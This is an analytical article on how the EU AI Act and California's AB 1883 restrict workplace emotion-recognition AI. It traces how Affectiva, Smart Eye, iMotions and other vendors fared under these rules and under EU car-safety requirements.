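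AB 1883 probably does not protect job applicants, although the use of emotion recognition on them was AI Now's chief example in 2019. The ban applies to tools that employers use "on employees", and the act defines an employee as a person employed by an employer. That would include an existing employee seeking promotion, but not an outside applicant in a video interview. The April version used the word "worker" and expressly included independent contractors, but it did not mention applicants either.

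### A call centre that switches from voice to text

In the EU, it is illegal for a call centre to use software that scores its agents' pitch, loudness and pace to identify which of them sound frustrated, because the software infers emotion from biometric data, in this case voice, at work. From January it will be illegal in California too, because the employer is using AI to recognise its employees' emotional state.

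The company then changes the software to transcribe each call, discard the audio and have a language model score the agent's words for frustration. The managers get much the same report, but the EU ban no longer applies, because the inference comes from text. The duty to give notice of emotion recognition no longer applies either, because it relies on the same definition. The GDPR still applies, and the high-risk rules for AI that evaluates workers will take effect in December 2027. A transcript that also marked sighs or a raised voice would be a harder case, because those marks come from the agent's voice.

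California's wording appears to cover both versions. Its definition of a surveillance tool includes anything that collects employees' "communications", and the ban applies regardless of the kind of data used to make the inference.

Some evidence supports the EU's narrower rule, since Dragut and colleagues found words considerably more reliable than faces as signs of emotion. But the agents can no more refuse the second system than the first. Language models have also made this kind of scoring cheap, so the gap in the rule matters more now than when the Commission drafted its proposal in 2021.

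### Objections from employers and rights groups

Business groups, including TechNet and the California Grocers Association, told legislators that a blanket ban would also prohibit legitimate tools, such as software that detects shouting or calls for help, in-vehicle systems that detect unsafe driving, and programs that flag inappropriate behaviour towards customers. Local governments worried that the bill would affect security cameras, key fobs and workplace chat. They also wrote that some of the technologies in the bill evoked "images from science fiction". The Assembly committee answered that companies were already selling them, and named Affectiva as its example for emotion recognition.

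The unions gave a more direct example. They wrote that MetLife and Humana had used software from Verint, formerly Cogito, to check that call-centre agents sounded happy and receptive, and that supervisors received reports on which agents had needed the most prompting. Oakland Privacy, a local advocacy group, argued that employers could achieve their legitimate aims by other methods. This seems right for shouting, which employers can detect from its loudness without inferring anger. It is less obvious for abusive behaviour towards customers, where tone is often the evidence.

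Employers won several concessions in the amendments. The final act does not restrict facial recognition or gait analysis, and it no longer mentions independent contractors. It keeps the ban on inferring emotions, but with the looser safety clause.

Rights groups, by contrast, object that the EU rule is too weak. EPIC, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, told the Dutch authority that emotion recognition rests on discredited studies and helps people in power control students and employees. It asked for a broad definition and either no exemptions or very narrow ones, according to Biometric Update's *EPIC emotion recognition tech violates EU fundamental rights*. The Commission's guidelines partly meet this request by interpreting the medical and safety exception strictly. They cannot extend the ban to uses that lawmakers removed from it, so it covers workplaces and schools but not police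 screening people for signs of anger.

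## What the limits closed and left open for Affectiva

Affectiva set its own limits long before these laws. In WBUR's *Why This Woman Wants Our AI To Understand Our Feelings* (2017), Rana el Kaliouby recalled that when the company left MIT in 2009, it decided to analyse people's emotions only with their consent. She called the rule "non-negotiable". It was also why the company had stayed out of surveillance and security, where people often do not know they are being watched.

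In October 2017 Affectiva joined the Partnership on AI, a coalition that Amazon, Apple, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft had founded to work on the ethics of AI. The following summer, Truthdig's *How Much All-Seeing AI Surveillance Is Too Much?* reported that Affectiva had turned down money from a CIA-backed venture capital fund. El Kaliouby said the company had avoided "any security, airport, even lie detection stuff". By February 2019, according to MIT Technology Review, Affectiva was lobbying for standards that would make emotion tracking opt-in across the industry.

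All these commitments came before AI Now's call for a ban in December 2019, so Affectiva did not adopt them in response to it. The date of the consent rule depends on el Kaliouby's memory eight years later, but the others were public at the time.

Affectiva ruled out spying, airports and lie detection, while AI Now was mainly worried about job interviews, insurance, medicine and schools. Affectiva's *Watch This AI Platform Assess Trump's and Clinton's Emotional Intelligence* notes that HireVue, AI Now's chief example, had used Affectiva's technology at least once, to analyse the televised debates between Donald Trump and Hillary Clinton. This does not show that HireVue scored job applicants with it, but the debate analysis fits poorly with the consent rule unless Trump and Clinton had both agreed to it, which seems unlikely.

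Affectiva's pledge still allowed the sale of software for monitoring employees who had agreed to be monitored, and the EU's later ban still allowed sales to airports.

### Why critics did not rely on the pledge

In 2018 the AI Now Institute wrote that internal governance at most technology companies was failing to make them accountable for their AI systems. Biometric Update reported that a year later the institute's founders told reporters that harmful uses were increasing even though everyone agreed on ethical principles, because breaking the principles had no consequences. The founders gave community groups, workers, journalists and researchers most of the credit for pressing companies and governments to set limits, in a passage quoted in The Next Web's *AI Now 2019 report slams government use of facial recognition, biased AI* (2019).

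One weakness of a company's pledge is that it does not bind competitors. When Google gave up a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage in 2018, Robert Work, the former official who had started the project, told reporters that other companies would continue the work. An airport that Affectiva turned away could have bought emotion recognition from another supplier.

A company can also change its policy or be sold. El Kaliouby told WBUR that Affectiva might one day reconsider its position on security work as safety became more of a concern. Smart Eye, which bought Affectiva in 2021, already had the US Air Force and Lockheed Martin as customers. Quartr's *Smart Eye (SEYE) Q1 2026 earnings summary* (May 2026) listed a "major" order from a police authority alongside contracts for detecting alcohol impairment, so the police may just want to test drivers. Nothing in the summary suggests that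 Smart Eye sells emotion recognition to police. If it did, it would be breaking a promise made by Affectiva's founder, but nobody could enforce that promise.

Membership of the Partnership on AI did not impose a rule either. Its main work on the subject, Greene's *The Ethics of AI and Emotional Intelligence*, drew on conversations with more than 200 people and offered companies a list of questions to consider. It also cited a 2019 British poll in which only 4% of respondents approved of analysing job candidates' faces for personality and mood.

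### From advertising to cars

Affectiva's early customers were advertisers. In 2014 MIT News named Kellogg and Unilever among its clients. It also quoted el Kaliouby's larger ambition "to become the emotion layer of the Internet", with software between people and every device they used. By its tenth anniversary the company had more than 50 employees and had just raised $26 million, after an earlier $34.3 million, according to Digital Trends.

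*The Emotional Face of Machine Learning*, from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, repeated a 2017 estimate that emotion detection would be worth nearly $30 billion a year worldwide by 2022. The estimate came from KBV Research, which sells market reports. *Emotion AI Will Not Fix the Workplace* cites a more recent forecast of $446.6 billion by 2032. Affectiva, which called itself the global leader in emotion AI, had revenue of $5 million in the year to March 2021. Either the forecasts included much more than software like Affectiva's or they were badly wrong, and they are poor evidence of how much business anyone has lost to the bans.

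On 25 May 2021 Smart Eye (2021) announced that it would buy Affectiva for $73.5 million, nearly fifteen times that revenue. Smart Eye had 84 production contracts with 12 of the 20 largest carmakers for systems that watch the driver's eyes. Affectiva's software observed the rest of the cabin. The companies said that together they could develop "interior sensing", which covers all the occupants, faster than their competitors. Smart Eye also wanted the profits from advertising research, where it said 70% of the world's largest advertisers used Affectiva's software.

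El Kaliouby described the deal more bluntly in AI in Business' *Empathic AI Making Headway; Skeptics Abound*, saying "We were on a path to compete". She also said her biggest lesson in twelve years was how hard it is to build a general-purpose emotion recogniser. A generic product got a customer 70% of the way, and the rest had to be built for each use. Microsoft gave a similar reason when it withdrew emotion scores from Azure Face.

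The timing makes it unlikely that the bans caused the sale. The two companies started talking at a trade show in 2020, more than a year before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The proposal came a month before the deal and did not yet ban emotion recognition at work. When Smart Eye completed the purchase in June 2021, the regulation it mentioned was the growing set of requirements for cars to monitor their drivers.

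### Car-safety rules and Smart Eye's growth

The EU adopted its General Safety Regulation in November 2019, a few weeks before AI Now called for a ban. The regulation has required drowsiness warnings in all new cars, vans, trucks and buses since July 2024, and distraction warnings since July 2026. A car can estimate drowsiness from steering, but in practice it needs a camera pointed at the driver's face to detect that the driver is looking at a phone. The regulation therefore created demand for software that tracks eyelids and gaze, though it does not require cars to detect whether the driver is angry.

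Smart Eye's income depends heavily on this demand, because carmakers pay it a royalty for the cars they build with its software. Quartr's *Smart Eye (SEYE) Q3 2024 earnings summary* reported that the company expected licence revenue to rise quickly as the EU's driver-monitoring rules reached more models. Quartr's *Smart Eye (SEYE) Q4 2025 earnings summary* again named the rules as a reason to expect strong sales in 2026.

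Those expectations have largely come true. Smart Eye (2025) reported that in the third quarter of 2025 its automotive business grew by 61% and Behavioral Research, the division that includes research software and advertising tests, grew by 18%. In the fourth quarter, automotive sales grew by 69%, not counting currency changes and acquisitions, while *Smart Eye Q4 review* (Benon, 2026) described "another tough quarter" for Behavioral Research. In the first quarter of 2026, automotive growth was 122%, and total sales reached 126.5 million Swedish kronor, up 40% on a year earlier.

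Total growth on the same basis was 54% in the second quarter, according to Smart Eye's *Interim Report Q2 January - June 2026*. In its *Interim Report Q3 January - September 2026*, published in November, the company announced an operating profit and attributed it to royalties.

The AI Act doesn't seem to have caused the weakness in Behavioral Research, even though that division sells most of what the Act calls emotion recognition. The company attributed the weak first quarter of 2026 to exchange rates, and the division was still growing by 18% two quarters after the ban took effect. The car-safety rules, however, have visibly affected sales.

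### Five uses under the two laws

The bans' effect on Affectiva's software depends on who uses it and on whom. The table applies the EU's AI Act and California's AB 1883 to five uses. Privacy laws such as the GDPR apply separately.

| Use | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising test with paid volunteers | Legal with notice; high-risk duties from December 2027 | AB 1883 does not apply |
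| Drowsiness alert in a private car | Not emotion recognition; new cars must have one | AB 1883 does not apply |
| Drowsiness alert in an employer's truck | Outside the ban | Probably legal |
| Mood score for the truck's driver | Illegal, with a possible exception for safety | Illegal from January 2027, unless the safety clause permits it |
| Laboratory research on students | Probably legal outside teaching, but untested | AB 1883 does not apply unless the students are employees |

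Neither law stops advertising testing, the business Affectiva started with. Pang (2022), in *How Transparency and Consent Can Build Trust in AI*, describes how the company asks for consent. Before the survey starts, participants can agree to be recorded, take the survey with the camera off, or leave. Clients see only results for the whole group, never the videos. This procedure probably goes further than the EU's requirement to tell people that a system is reading their emotions.

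The software's errors also matter less when it reports results for a group. If an advertiser wants to know whether a joke made viewers smile more than the scene before it, random mistakes about individuals partly cancel out over several hundred people. Averaging does not remove consistent mistakes, so software that wrongly detects contempt in the faces of one ethnic group would still mislead the advertiser.

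According to Pang, Affectiva's technology cannot identify people from their faces. If a court adopted the GDPR's narrower definition of biometric data, the advertising test would therefore fall outside the Act's rules on emotion recognition.

In a private car, the legal position depends on what the software infers. A drowsiness alert detects fatigue, which the AI Act treats as a physical state rather than an emotion. If the same camera also chose music to suit the driver's mood, the car would contain an emotion recognition system. A carmaker may sell such a system in the EU under the same conditions as the advertising test. The product is realistic, since Smart Eye mentioned "wellness, comfort and entertainment" as uses for interior sensing when it bought Affectiva.

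A drowsiness alert remains legal when an employer owns the vehicle, but the handling of its data matters more. The General Safety Regulation requires the built-in warning to process its data inside the vehicle, delete it immediately and keep it from third parties. A haulage company that wants a report on which drivers were tired needs a separate system and a justification under the GDPR. Business groups had worried that California's AB 1883 would prohibit in-vehicle safety systems, but a drowsiness alert should be allowed, because drowsiness is not an emotion in ordinary language and a camera that watches eyelids does not collect neural data.

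The mood score is the hardest of the five. In February 2024, Michel Valstar, the founder of the British company Blueskeye AI, argued in the company's *What does the EU AI Act mean for Affective Computing* that a system may recognise that a driver is emotionally distracted and take a safety measure, whether or not the driver is an employee. A year later, the Commission's guidelines limited the safety exception to cases where no less intrusive method would work. A distraction warning based on gaze is less intrusive and already compulsory, so the case for also measuring anger is fairly weak. An alert that stayed in the cab might still qualify for the exception, but a weekly mood report for the driver's manager would not.

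In California the same report would be illegal unless a court reads the safety clause as a separate permission and accepts that the report serves safety. California's law, AB 1883, restricts only the employer, whereas the EU's ban would stop Smart Eye from selling a mood score for use on employed drivers. AB 1883 probably does not protect drivers who are independent contractors, which matters because Affectiva listed ride-sharing companies as well as fleet managers among its automotive customers. In the EU, the ban would protect a ride-share driver but not a passenger seen by the same camera, just as it protects call-centre workers but not the customers they speak to.

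### iMotions and research on students and staff

Smart Eye bought iMotions, a Danish research-software company, in November 2021 for about 403 million kronor (Smart Eye, 2021). It still owned both iMotions and Affectiva in December 2025, as shown by a company release that describes Smart Eye as "supported by Affectiva and iMotions" (Smart Eye, 2025). Affectiva's advertising product now appears under the iMotions name, and links in Pang's post lead to iMotions' website.

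iMotions has published a statement on how the AI Act affects its customers. It accepts that its facial expression analysis and voice analysis are emotion recognition systems, and says it made the assessment together with the suppliers of those functions. It does not name the suppliers, though Affectiva is presumably one of them. The admission is significant because a vendor could have tried to argue that its software only measures facial movements, which the Act does not restrict.

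Although the company argues that the ban does not cover research on student volunteers, it advises customers to avoid studies during lectures, tests and exams until the authorities give more guidance. It makes the same argument about employees who take part in studies run by their employer's research division, but tells customers to analyse the risks thoroughly.

The argument is weaker for employees, who may find it harder than students to refuse a request from their employer, even if the research division promises not to share the results with their manager. But a study whose results stay separate from appraisal and promotion seems no more dangerous than the agent training that the Commission allows in call centres. No court decision supports either argument.

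iMotions wrote the statement before the Commission published its guidelines in February 2025. It later added a note promising to review its position and perhaps update it. At the end of July 2026 the note was still there and the advice had not changed, so customers still had to compare it with the guidelines themselves.

In California, AB 1883 would not normally affect a university's study of its students. If the volunteers were teaching assistants or other employees, the university might have to show that the laboratory software is not a workplace surveillance tool.

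### How other vendors responded

HireVue gave up facial analysis before any ban required it to. It stopped using the feature in March 2020, three months after AI Now's report, and announced the change ten months later (Maurer, 2021, *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*). Public criticism may have made the decision easier.

Valstar, a founder of Blueskeye, expected the company to gain from regulation. He thought the AI Act would seriously hold back innovation and that small companies would struggle with its requirements for documentation, testing and risk management. He predicted that many would buy services from Blueskeye instead, since it already worked in heavily regulated industries. This was a forecast about his own company, and the postponement of the high-risk rules until December 2027 has delayed any test of it.

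*EU AI Act Shock* (Scott, 2026), a strongly worded column published in April on the trade site UC Today, reported that a handful of call-centre software vendors had quietly removed emotion and engagement scores from their European products while keeping transcription and summaries. Others were calling their software "expression detection", and many were still selling voice-based mood monitoring for employees, more than a year after the EU had banned it. Scott names none of these companies, so his account is hard to check. But under the Commission's guidelines, renaming would not exempt software that still infers how an employee feels.
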